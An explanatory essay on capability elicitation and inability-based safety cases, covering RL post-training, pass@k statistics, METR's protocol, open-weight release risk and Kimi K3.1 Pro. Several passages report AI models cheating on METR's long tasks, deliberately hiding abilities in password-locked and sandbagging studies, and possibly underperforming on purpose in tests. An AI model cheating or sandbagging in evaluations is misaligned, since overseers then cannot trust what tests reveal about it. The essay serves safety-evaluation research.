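Practising skills separately often fails to teach a model to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) found that models trained on two mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each but usually failed when a problem needed both. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on combined tasks improves the separate skills, but practice on the separate skills doesn't reliably improve performance on combined tasks. The separate skills still matter. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) trained models to combine facts from memory with facts in the prompt, and found that reinforcement learning generalised well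 only when the model could already use each kind.

An exception occurs when a model can identify the right steps but makes too many mistakes carrying them out. If a problem takes five independent steps and each has a 30% chance of success, the chance of getting all five right is 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Raising each step to 70% raises the total to 17%, about 70 times as much. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* trained models only on single steps in invented algebraic systems. Of the longer problems that the models had failed in all 128 attempts, 22.6% became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of 60%.

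The paper counts these as new abilities, but that depends on stopping at 128 attempts. A model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would probably fail all 128 times, but it would have a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts.

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) had a model with 4 billion weights simplify logic circuits. After reinforcement learning, it found valid solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. They also trained a small transformer from scratch on rules for rewriting strings of symbols, so they knew everything it had learned and could check each step. Reinforcement learning turned the simple rules into reliable longer strategies, while training it to imitate correct answers led to many invalid shortcuts.

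So far, these gains have come mostly from combining skills the models already had. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested models on writing programs that simulate moving objects. Reinforcement learning taught them to combine skills in ways they had almost never managed before. But on problems with a qualitatively different kind of motion, such as paths that repeat perfectly, their success rate stayed near zero.

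### Right answers from bad reasoning

With enough attempts, a model can also get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has a one in a thousand chance of being right, and 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right answer. *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts* (Deng, 2026) reports that the small mathematics model Mathstral-7B scored 58% on the 2025 AIME and 63% on the 2026 one with that many attempts. Both scores are slightly below the 64% expected from random guessing.

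On one of those problems, Mathstral gave 3 right answers in each of two sets of 2,048 attempts. A random half of either set has about an 87.5% chance of including at least one of the 3, so Mathstral's pass@1024 for that problem was 87.5%. All six right answers came from faulty reasoning. In one, the model added 1/9, 1/18 and 1/18 and got 7/18 instead of 2/9.

Deng had two AI models judge 239 correct answers, with a further review where they disagreed. Of the 239, 231 (96.7%) depended on a serious error. Deng chose problems that one model had solved and another had not, which are mostly problems where success is rare, so the figure does not apply to correct answers in general.

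Luck can make a base model appear to catch up with its trained version, or make training appear to create an ability. Deng trained Mathstral by reinforcement learning while showing it a smaller model's wrong solutions to unrelated problems. The trained model found right answers to 13 of the 60 problems from 2025 and 2026 that the original had failed in all 4,096 attempts. It reached the right answer to one of them 74 times, and the judges considered 5 of those solutions rigorous, which suggests a real gain. It reached the right answer to another 6 times, always through faulty reasoning.

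Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read some of the solutions. They found at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school mathematics questions that a base model answered correctly less than 5% of the time. On the AIME, they found sound solutions to five of the six hard problems they could judge. Their programming results are also hard to explain by luck, since a random guess will almost never pass a full set of tests. Their main finding therefore holds despite the objection, but AIME scores from a thousand attempts deserve little weight unless somebody has read the solutions.

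### Qu's experiment with digit strings

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can do beforehand. The study, published in November, proposes two measurements to make before training:

- Full-solution support is how often the model produces a complete correct solution within a feasible number of attempts. Qu estimates it with pass@k.
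- Primitive coverage is how well the model performs each step when someone tells it which step to do and supplies the right starting point. Qu uses the score of the weakest step, because one unreliable step can spoil the whole solution.

Together they give three regimes, which correspond roughly to the three students.

| Regime | Complete solutions | Separate steps | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
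| Amplification | Appear at least sometimes | Reliable | Reinforcement learning |
| Composition-limited | Very rare or absent | Reliable | Examples of combinations, hints or easier problems, unless rare successes give reinforcement learning a start |
| Acquisition-limited | Very rare or absent | At least one is missing or unreliable | Teaching the missing step |

Qu also suggests measuring how much a hint helps by giving the model the first few steps of a correct solution and seeing how much more often it finishes the rest. If a model solves whole problems but fails on the separate steps, Qu advises checking the test first, since the model may be using another method or a shortcut.

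Qu tested the framework with two operations on strings of five digits. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F and then G to 48213 gives 82134 and then 12134. Each problem combined two to four operations and included both F and G. A program checked every intermediate string as well as the answer, which largely rules out success by luck.

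Qu prepared several versions of three small models, which had 1 to 1.7 billion weights. Some versions learned only F, and others learned both operations separately. Some then saw 100 or 300 examples of combinations. Qu tested every version on 150 held-out problems, with 64 attempts at each, and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the success rate on a single attempt before and after the reinforcement learning, averaged over three training runs.

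| Preparation | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.003 → 0.172 | 0.001 → 0.234 | 0.005 → 0.399 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0.476 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 0.064 → 0.452 | 0.548 → 0.979 | 0.046 → 0.311 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 0.751 → 0.988 | 0.960 → 0.989 | 0.192 → 0.868 |

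In the fourth row, all three models could perform F and G almost perfectly, but none solved any of the 150 problems in 64 attempts each. After identical training, Gemma succeeded on 47.6% of its attempts, while the two Qwen models stayed at zero.

Qu looked for the reason in Gemma's training logs. Before training, Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. That is as little as one success in about 21,000 attempts, but training could reward those successes, and each one made the next more likely. The held-out test had only 9,600 attempts, so a model that succeeds once in 21,000 would more likely than not fail all of them. The test therefore made the three models look equally incapable, even though Gemma could already solve a few problems occasionally.

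This explanation fits how reinforcement learning works and the rest of the table, where models improved only if they could already produce some complete solutions. But Qu arrived at it after seeing the result, and gives the count of early successes only for Gemma. The explanation would be more convincing if the Qwen models had no early successes on the same 2,000 problems.

The experiment gives less support to the second measurement. After 300 combinations, models that had never practised G alone still failed almost every time when asked to perform it alone, yet they used it correctly inside some longer solutions and improved with training. A tester who checked G alone would have concluded that they lacked a necessary skill. Qu accepts that the study does not show that testing the steps separately improves predictions. But knowing the steps did make the models easier to teach. A model that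 knew both operations could start learning from 100 combinations, while one that knew only F could not.

Larger models may behave differently, and real tasks rarely divide into two known operations. A proof or a program usually has several valid solutions with different steps, so a tester may not know which skills to check. Qu also does not yet have a principled way to set the thresholds between the regimes.

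### What a model can reach in practice

In May 2026, Li and Liu proposed a general criterion in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They define a model's accessible support as everything it can practically produce with a finite budget for sampling, search and training. In their terms, post-training elicits an ability if it makes something within that range more likely, and creates one if it extends the range.

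The word "practically" is necessary because a language model gives almost any text a probability above zero. Without a budget, it would "contain" every correct answer in the way that a blank hard drive contains every program. Li and Liu illustrate this with a standard formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If the base model gives an answer y the probability p₀(y), and the reward is R(y), the trained model's probability is:

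q(y) = p₀(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z.

β is the strength of the penalty, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the right answer starts with a one in a million chance, right answers earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, and β is 0.05. The formula multiplies the odds of the right answer by e²⁰, about 485 million, which makes it 99.8% likely. If its original probability is exactly zero, it stays at zero.

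Just reweighting what a model can already produce could therefore turn a very rare success into a near certainty. But the formula describes the best possible outcome and leaves out the work of finding the right answer. In practice, the model has to produce that answer during training before it can be rewarded, as the two Qwen models show.

On this definition, you can't tell whether an ability is new just from the training method used. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's solutions, can create new abilities. Reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more frequent. But Li and Liu think it can help create abilities when developers combine it with search, tools or rewards for good intermediate steps, which let a model get past points where it would otherwise nearly always fail.

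Under the proposal, whether training created or revealed Gemma's ability to combine F and G depends on the budget of attempts. If the budget is the 9,600 attempts in Qu's held-out test, the ability was out of reach, so training created it. If the budget is the 128,000 attempts at the training problems, the ability was within reach, so training revealed it. Li and Liu accept that the boundary changes with the budget, and they do not claim that there is a single correct way to measure it.

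Their proposal therefore restates the dispute as a question of budget. This is still an improvement, because people who agree on a budget can measure whether an ability was within it. The right budget depends on the decision. An employer who needs someone to do algebra tomorrow can hire only the first student, or perhaps the second, while a college can admit all three. Similarly, someone who can only send questions to a model is limited to sampling, but anyone with the weights can train it, sometimes with little computing power. Each of Deng's training runs took roughly 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

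Agreeing on how many attempts to give a model doesn't settle how far training can build on a small success. Yuan and colleagues trained their model on problems that combined two functions, and it improved on problems that chained five, which it could rarely solve before training even in 1,024 attempts. Testing a base model only on the hardest version of a task can therefore miss what training would make possible, because an occasional success on an easier version may be enough for training to build on.

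## What a failed attempt to bring out an ability shows

Testers who never see a model succeed at a task often conclude that it can't do the task. That conclusion depends on four assumptions:

1. The model failed, and not the test.
2. The model would keep failing if it made many more attempts under the same conditions.
3. It would also fail at the real tasks that the test tasks stand for.
4. It would fail with every other prompt, tool or round of training that the modification budget allows.

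More attempts at the same test can show whether a model would keep failing it, but they help little in judging how it would do on other tasks.

Even deciding whether the model failed can be hard. METR often reports a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model's cheating made this figure very uncertain. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the time horizon was 11.3 hours if the cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were left out, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A run in which the model cheats doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly, so no scoring rule is clearly right.

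Tasks too hard for the best models had also become scarce. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could solve almost all of them. With so few failures, a handful of disputed runs can change the estimate substantially.

### METR's procedure

METR's elicitation guidelines are meant to make failures more informative. Testers improve the model as much as they can on one set of tasks, then measure it on a separate set they haven't used before. This keeps them from mistaking a trick that suits a few familiar tasks for a real improvement.

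The model first gets at least basic fine-tuning in following instructions, using tools and working as an agent. It also gets the best available scaffolding, which should let it reason in writing, run commands and handle tasks too long to fit in its input. Testers use the best-performing version of the model. They then read the failed runs and sort the failures by how easy they would be to fix.

| Kind of failure | Example | On practice tasks | On test tasks |
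|---|---|---|---|
| Easily fixed ("spurious") | The software cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses | Fix it | Fix it and rerun, or count a success |
| Trade-off | The agent uses one tool too often | Look for a fix that suits varied tasks | Leave it, or fix every such case |
| Deep ("real") | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Try to fix it | Leave it as a failure |

METR counts a failure caused by the model's habits as easily fixed if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could notice and correct it. The failure should also recur in the same direction, as when a model keeps assuming that tasks are easier than they are. Testers end practice once they have fixed all the easy failures and dealt with every major kind of deeper failure. If new kinds keep appearing, they may stop after tackling the five most important causes of failure.

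METR (2024) turned this into an example protocol for a modification budget of a small team, a few million dollars and about a month. The protocol groups tasks into levels, each covering tasks four times as long as those in the level below, and adds up the success rates. A model that succeeds on 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the tasks at successive levels scores 3.34. This converts to 4^3.34, or about 103 minutes (1.7 hours).

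Testers then add an allowance for what more elicitation might achieve. If they expect an improvement of half a level, the figure doubles to 3.4 hours. METR's study of GPT-4 was meant to help with such estimates, but choosing the allowance still depends largely on judgment.

At the end, testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and that their allowance is large enough. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might bring large gains within a week, and it does not ask testers to rule out every method. A model can therefore pass the procedure without meeting the strict definition of inability, which requires every change possible with the available resources to fail.

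Deciding which failures are deep is the weakest part of METR's protocol. Its examples of deep failures include difficulty with logic and poor reasoning about probabilities. Both would have looked deep in March 2024, when METR published the protocol, but the first reasoning models came out six months later and were much better at this kind of problem. A "deep" failure may just be one that nobody has learned to fix yet. METR's *Resources* acknowledges that testers can underestimate a model by misclassifying failures, and overestimate it by excusing too many of them. The work is also laborious, because someone has to read every test run that falls short of full marks. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines, and called its advice "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

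### What 300 failures rule out

Suppose a model attempts a task 300 times and never succeeds. If its chance of success on each attempt is p, and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

If a model fails all of 300 attempts, testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 1%. (For any large number of failures n with no successes, the bound is roughly 3/n.) But a model with a 1% success rate would succeed about ten times in 1,000 attempts, and would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of failing them all.

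| Attempts without a success | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance of a success in 1,000 more attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | Nearly 100% |
| 300 | 1% | Nearly 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1% |

To be 95% confident that users have less than a 5% chance of any success, testers need about 58 times as many failed attempts as users will make. For 1,000 user attempts, that is about 58,000 failed tests, which is a serious problem when a single success can do the damage.

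A success rate of zero fits 300 failures even better than a rate of 1% does, so the upper bound is not an estimate of the true rate. How worried testers should be depends on what they had reason to believe before the test. If they considered every success rate from 0 to 100% equally likely, then after 300 failures there is a 77% chance of at least one success in the next 1,000 attempts. If they thought there was a 50% chance that the model lacked the ability completely, and otherwise considered all rates equally likely, that chance is about 0.25%.

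Evidence from other tasks can help in choosing between such starting points. A model that solves a slightly easier version of a task half the time may well solve the harder one occasionally, but a model that fails even the simplest versions probably won't, unless the test is faulty. These calculations don't account for further training, which raised the score of one of Qu's models above zero.

### Attempts that fail together

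The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Three hundred attempts may be ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. If the model either always or never solves a given task, the repeats add no information, and the upper bound is 9.5% of tasks instead of 1%. If a bug cuts off the instructions in every run, all 300 failures have one cause and are not evidence about the model.

A single attempt at each task isn't enough either. METR found that results can vary greatly between runs with the same agent and prompt, even at a setting meant to remove randomness from the model's choice of words. Its protocol therefore has testers repeat all the tasks until the whole 95% confidence interval lies below the danger threshold. If it never does, they treat the model as having crossed the threshold. They also have to correct for stopping early, because checking after every round gives them several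 chances to clear a model by luck.

Real tasks may also differ from the test tasks in ways that repeating the tests would not reveal. Suppose testers try a model only on well-protected computers and it always fails. If 2% of real computers are old and poorly protected, and the model can break into half of those, it will succeed in 1% of attempts on real computers chosen at random. An attacker who looks for weak targets will succeed much more often. People also learn from failure, so their thousandth attempt may be far better than their first.

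Another difficulty is work without clear right answers, which developers can't easily use for reinforcement learning. A comment on the forum post *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad* suggests that models' ability at such work may be less well elicited. As a rough upper limit, it proposes assuming that better elicitation could make models as good at messier tasks as they are at the kinds of task used in their training. This is suitably cautious for a safety test, but would often be too high as a forecast, since some messy tasks are harder.

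### What people could do and what the model might do

Testers also need to decide whose behaviour their attempts are meant to represent, the users' or the model's. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by Josh Clymer of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation sets an upper limit on what people could achieve with a model by prompting it, giving it tools or fine-tuning it. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation sets an upper limit on what the model itself might do in use when it meets inputs that bring out dangerous behaviour.

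In each case, the developer replaces something it can't trust with a stand-in that should be at least as dangerous. It replaces human attackers with a red team of testers who play their part, and the model with a version set up to behave as badly as the real one plausibly might.

A test that finds people can't misuse a model may not show whether the model would do harm by itself. If a red team can't get a customer-service model to help with a burglary, the developer learns something about whether burglars could misuse it, but much less about whether the model might delete customers' records by itself after receiving an unusual message. A model might also underperform on purpose during a test, which would make its failures a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

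Both limits are easier to set if the model and its surroundings stay the same. For human attackers, setting the limit then means comparing the red team's labour and skill with theirs. Clymer gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, who are probably more numerous and more skilled than the lone terrorists they represent. For the model's own behaviour, the developer knows which tools the model will have and roughly what inputs it will receive, so it can build the stand-in for those conditions.

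Clymer deals with changing conditions by treating them as fixed within each period and repeating the tests as scaffolding and post-training improve. The red team can use whatever new methods outsiders publish. This works only while the model is secure on the developer's own servers, where the developer can still respond to a bad result. Once anyone can download the weights, the red team would have to match the whole machine-learning research community, and no company can hire a team able to do that.

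The comparison of skill is convincing for a few determined attackers. It is less convincing for a popular service, where even unskilled users may together make far more attempts than any red team, and one lucky success may be enough.

### Recovering abilities that researchers had hidden

To measure how well elicitation works, researchers need models whose real ability they know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. Each model performed well if the prompt contained a password, and like a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

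In programming and mathematics, fine-tuning on a single correct example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance in models with about 7 billion weights. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Examples from one subject often brought back the ability in other subjects too.

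Poor examples from a weaker model were much less effective. Models trained on them did better than the weaker model but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many examples they saw. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens the conclusions from Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3. Anthropic had fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier version of Claude, then tested it for dangerous abilities, including help with weapons and cyberattacks.

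When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good examples, they rewarded the models for right answers. These methods recovered most of the hidden ability in programming but did worse in mathematics, where the models' visible answers were so poor that there was little to reward.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a contest between two teams of researchers. One team prepared five models, two of which hid an ability, and the other had to identify which models did. After 160 person-hours studying the models without training them, the second team classified only one of the five correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly.

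Recovering the abilities was easier than identifying the models that hid them. Training on one correct example of the task restored full performance in both of these models. The team did this with one model during the contest but ran out of time to try it on the other model's tool-using tasks, where later analysis found it would have raised the score by 35 percentage points. Prompting was unreliable. Training on different tasks helped with the model that hid its ability across many kinds of task, but not with the one that hid it on a single kind.

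The team struggled to identify the models that were hiding an ability, partly because training also improved some that were hiding nothing, in one case by 10 percentage points on GPQA Diamond. This matters little for a claim that a model can't do a task. If one example is enough to bring the model up to the required level, the claim is wrong, whatever caused the earlier failures. But testers should check what the model has learned. Most models became almost perfect at tic-tac-toe after one example, because the opponent always played the same way and they could win by repeating the same moves.

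These results probably show elicitation under favorable conditions. Taylor and colleagues studied only ten models across a practice round and the main contest, using tasks with clear right answers, and they warn that abilities hidden behind a password may be easier to recover than others. Detection is no more dependable than elicitation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) notes that methods that look for deception in a model's internal activity work differently from model to model.

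Even so, a failure after training on correct examples is much stronger evidence of inability than a failure after prompting. Testers can get this evidence only if somebody can write correct examples. If no person has the ability, testers have to rely on rewards, which work only if the model sometimes succeeds and testers can recognise its successes.

### How one model's failure becomes a claim about AI

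Many published claims about what AI cannot do rest on far less work than this. In *Frontier Lag*, an audit first posted in May 2026, Gringras and Salahshoor examined academic papers that test language models in fields such as medicine, law, programming and education. They started with 112,303 candidate papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and kept 18,574. An AI model extracted the details, mostly from abstracts, and they checked a sample by hand.

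The models tested in these papers were often old. In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index than the best model available at the time. That is about nine months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. The gap was growing by about 4 points a year. Among papers from early 2026, the most common main models were still GPT-4o, released in 2024, and GPT-4, released in 2023.

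The size of the gap is uncertain because most researchers don't report when they ran their tests. Only 18.4% of the papers with readable full text gave a date, so for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. When they assumed a year instead, the median gap fell to 3.83 points. The gap was also smaller, at 3.52 points, among the 746 papers that gave a usable date and tested a model with a score on the index. The papers do lag behind, but perhaps by much less than the headline figure.

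Readers often can't tell how much researchers did to bring out a model's abilities. Of 524 papers that tested a model capable of reasoning and had readable full text, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was switched on. Among abstracts, only 2.2% did. For models that can use tools, 5.6% of the full texts reported whether the model had any. Some of these researchers may have used good settings without reporting them.

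The conclusions are often much broader than the tests. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts (95% confidence interval 47.3% to 57.9%) word their conclusions as if they applied to AI in general, not just the models tested. The odds of this rose by about 23% a year. They give an invented but typical example in which a study tests GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, without reasoning, tools or web search. The abstract concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", and a newspaper reports that AI fails at it. A doctor who reads only the headline can't tell that this claim about every model with any modification budget is based on one model with a minimal budget.

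The 52.5% includes papers with favourable conclusions, so it does not mean that half of the papers claim AI can't do something. Papers with negative conclusions also did not test models significantly further behind the best available than papers with positive ones did. But if an old model could do a task, newer ones probably can too, whereas an old model's failure may be no evidence that newer ones would fail.

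Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the tests with better models, so nobody knows how many of the negative conclusions would change. They estimate that researchers would need about two sentences to state the exact model version, whether reasoning was turned on, and the scope of the claim.

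## Safety cases that rest on a model lacking an ability

Doctors may ignore a useful tool if researchers wrongly report that AI can't diagnose an illness, but a developer that wrongly concludes its model can't help with a serious cyberattack may release it without the safeguards it needs. Developers still rely on such conclusions because inability is the simplest reason to think a model is safe. If a model can't do something, it doesn't matter who is using it or what they ask for.

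Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) wrote out an argument of this kind for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the UK government's AI Safety Institute. Their template sets out what a developer would have to establish and where the argument could go wrong, but contains no results for any actual model.

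### How the cyber safety case works

Companies that run railways, aircraft and nuclear plants already write safety cases. The writer starts with a broad claim and reduces it to narrower ones until evidence can support each of them directly. One method, decomposition, splits a claim into parts. "The model poses no unacceptable cyber risk" becomes one claim for each way an attack could happen, and this step is valid only if the list of ways is complete. The other method, substitution, replaces a claim with one that is easier to test. "The model is bad at finding software flaws" becomes "the model scores badly on these flaw-finding exercises", which is valid only if the exercises resemble the real work. The writer should also list the "defeaters", the known ways the argument could fail.

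The template goes from the broad claim to test results in five steps:

1. Divide cyberattacks into known and new kinds. Nobody can test for an attack that nobody has thought of, so for new kinds the developer promises to watch for them, revise the safety case and take the model offline if necessary.
2. For known kinds, describe the attacker, the method and the target. The worked example is a technically competent person with no security training who looks for flaws in critical infrastructure.
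3. Choose proxy tasks, which are exercises that stand in for the attack. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.
4. Set the danger level at the score of a somewhat more skilled person, a "cybersecurity apprentice".
5. Show that the untrained person still scores below the apprentice when using the model, and that the testers brought out what the model can do.

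Developers should at least test the least demanding attacks. If a model can't help with those, it probably can't help with harder ones either.

### The premises of the inability argument

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sums up the inability argument as a claim that a system is not capable enough to cause serious harm "even if it attempts to". Turning this into a decision to release a model takes more premises than the sentence suggests. Some are in the cyber template, and others are in the rules Anthropic used in 2025:

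1. A model that scores below the danger level on the test tasks can't do the real harm or help anyone else do it.
2. The testers brought out as much ability as an adversary could with today's methods.
3. The safety margin is larger than anything better methods will add before the next test.
4. The weights stay under the developer's control.
5. The developer tests again before the margin runs out.

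If all five hold, no attacker the developer has considered can use the model to cause the harm before the next test.

Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as true or false, but they suggest that developers could give probabilities instead. A developer who is 95% sure of each of five premises, and whose doubts are independent, should be only 77% sure that all five hold (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). To be 95% sure of all five, the developer would need to be about 99% sure of each. If a premise is false, the argument no longer gives a reason to think that an attack is impossible, though an attack may still not happen.

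### How the premises can fail

Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to mark because the player either finds the text or doesn't, but real networks are messier, and the people defending them react. The danger threshold also depends on how well human volunteers do, and volunteers may try less hard than criminals. A developer that wants to release its model has a reason to choose tasks the model is bad at. Some attack methods are secret, so the list of attacks may be incomplete. The best response to these problems is to choose tasks that are easier than the real attack but that any attacker must be able to do, and to have outsiders check the choice. Governments can help with secret methods by telling developers what to test for.

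Even thorough testers may get less out of a model than an adversary would. A government's hackers might have a private collection of software flaws to train it on, and people who discover better techniques may keep them secret. Goemans and colleagues recommend matching the elicitation effort to the attacker. Modest effort may be enough for a safety case about amateurs, but one about well-funded attackers needs the best prompts, tools and fine-tuning available. To allow for the remaining doubt, they would set the danger level conservatively. They considered it very unlikely that the models of 2024 could underperform on purpose, a judgment that needs to be reassessed for each new generation.

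Keeping the weights secure is hard, partly because the inability argument can justify weak security. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a model that the company had shown to be well below its danger thresholds could stay under the lower of two security standards, which was meant to stop most opportunistic attackers. A determined thief might therefore steal the model and improve it. Anthropic sensibly assumed in its tests that theft was possible and left a margin for what a thief could do with the model in the following months, although a thief can keep the weights for years.

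The developer also has to retest in time. In 2025 Anthropic's rules called for a full reassessment when a model's performance in risky areas had improved by as much as a fourfold increase in training compute would produce, or when six months of new fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated. Anthropic had lengthened the interval from three months to six in October 2024 because frequent testing left its teams too little time to test well. A fixed interval can miss a sudden advance, so a developer should also retest when somebody publishes a much better method. Retesting helps only if the developer acts on a bad result, and Goemans and colleagues point out that companies have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.

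### How large the margin has to be

Suppose a model scores 40% on a test and its developer has set the danger level at 60%. METR found that OpenAI's post-training had added about 26 percentage points to GPT-4's performance. A later gain of that size would take this model to 66%, above the danger level. To stay below 60% after such a gain, the model would have to start below 34%.

Measurement error can make the safety margin smaller than it appears, even before anyone improves the model. With 100 independent tasks, a score of 40% has a 95% confidence interval from about 30% to 50%. If the danger level is 60%, the true margin could be as little as 10 points, rather than the measured 20.

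But the 26 points came from a different test, and there is no simple way to apply them to the new one. GPT-4's success rate rose from about 5% to about 30%, which multiplied its odds of success by eight. If the same kind of work had the same effect on the odds in the new test, a model that started at 40% would reach 84%. The work might also add nothing if it helped only with tasks the model could already do.

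| Assumed effect of the later work | Score after starting at 40% | Starting score needed to stay below 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 26 points | 66% | Below 34% |
| Multiplies the odds of success by 8 | 84% | Below 16% |
| Helps only with tasks already solved | 40% | Below 60% |

The mix of tasks matters too. A small improvement in skill can take a model from failing most of a test to passing most of it if the tasks are about equally hard, but may add only a few points if they range from trivial to nearly impossible. The starting point also matters. METR's 26-point gain came from turning a raw base model into a usable product, and a finished model already includes that gain. METR's further work on GPT-4 added at most 8 points, while DeepSeek's reinforcement learning added 55 on a mathematics competition, so a developer could defend almost any margin by choosing which precedent to cite.

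Anthropic's original policy set a fixed margin, a "6× buffer", but the company replaced it in October 2024 with informal estimates of future gains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still explains in its list of past changes that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. That was fair, since several techniques that Davidson and colleagues studied were worth more than a sixfold increase in training compute on some tasks, so a buffer of that size could have failed. An informal estimate is more flexible, but outsiders can't easily tell when it is too low.

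### Hosted models and open-weight models

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistaken claim that the model lacks an ability. It can test the model again when better methods appear, watch how customers use it, add safeguards, or withdraw it. The margin therefore has to last only until the company next tests the model and has had time to respond.

Developers of open-weight models can test a model again after release but can't act on the result. Their safety margin therefore has to cover every method developed later, and those methods will get cheaper. If the cost of a given modification falls by a factor of three each year, one that costs $10 million today will cost about $120,000 in four years. A claim that ordinary criminals can't get the missing ability out of the model could therefore be true at release and become false later, even though the released weights haven't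 changed.

Safeguards offer little protection for an open-weight model, because users can remove them. Anthropic acknowledged in its 2025 policy that a model with public weights might be unable to pass tests of its safeguards. The safety case for releasing a capable open-weight model therefore depends heavily on the claim that it lacks a dangerous ability, which is the hardest claim to support for such a model.

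Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI studied how dangerous the model could become if an adversary trained it further for harm in biology or cybersecurity. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) assumed a skilled adversary who had a computing budget of millions of dollars but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. Overall, the modified model remained less capable than OpenAI's o3, which was itself below the company's "High" danger level. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers also concluded that the modified model was below that level.

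This is much better evidence than a test of the model as released, because it includes a stated modification budget. But it covers only the methods of 2025, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they might not have reached the model's maximum ability.

Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models and found that it might slightly increase the biology capabilities already available. This is an argument about marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what exists. It is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable one for free. But they warned that it can fail over a series of releases. If each new model scores 3 points above the best one available, ten releases raise the level by 30 points, even though each developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small.

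### Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro less capable of harm before release by removing cyberattack material from its training. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (AsiaOne, 2026) reported that the announcement came amid growing fears about AI-powered hacking.

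Moonshot's step doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. A model that scores 81% can plainly still hack. The result suggests that much of its hacking skill came from something other than the removed material, perhaps general programming skill. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) reports that the weights became public on November 4, so anyone with suitable data can now try to restore the lost skill.

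A safety margin based on the older model's score could have been too small. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as built on the same base as Kimi K3, differing mainly in post-training. If the danger level for this test had been set at 60%, Kimi K3's score of 33% would have left a margin of 27 points, just enough to cover the 26-point gain in the example above. More post-training then added 48 points, even without the cyberattack material. Few outsiders could have paid for that much training, so Kimi K3 may well have been safe from most attackers at first. But its weights were already public, and the company that improved them has now published the result.

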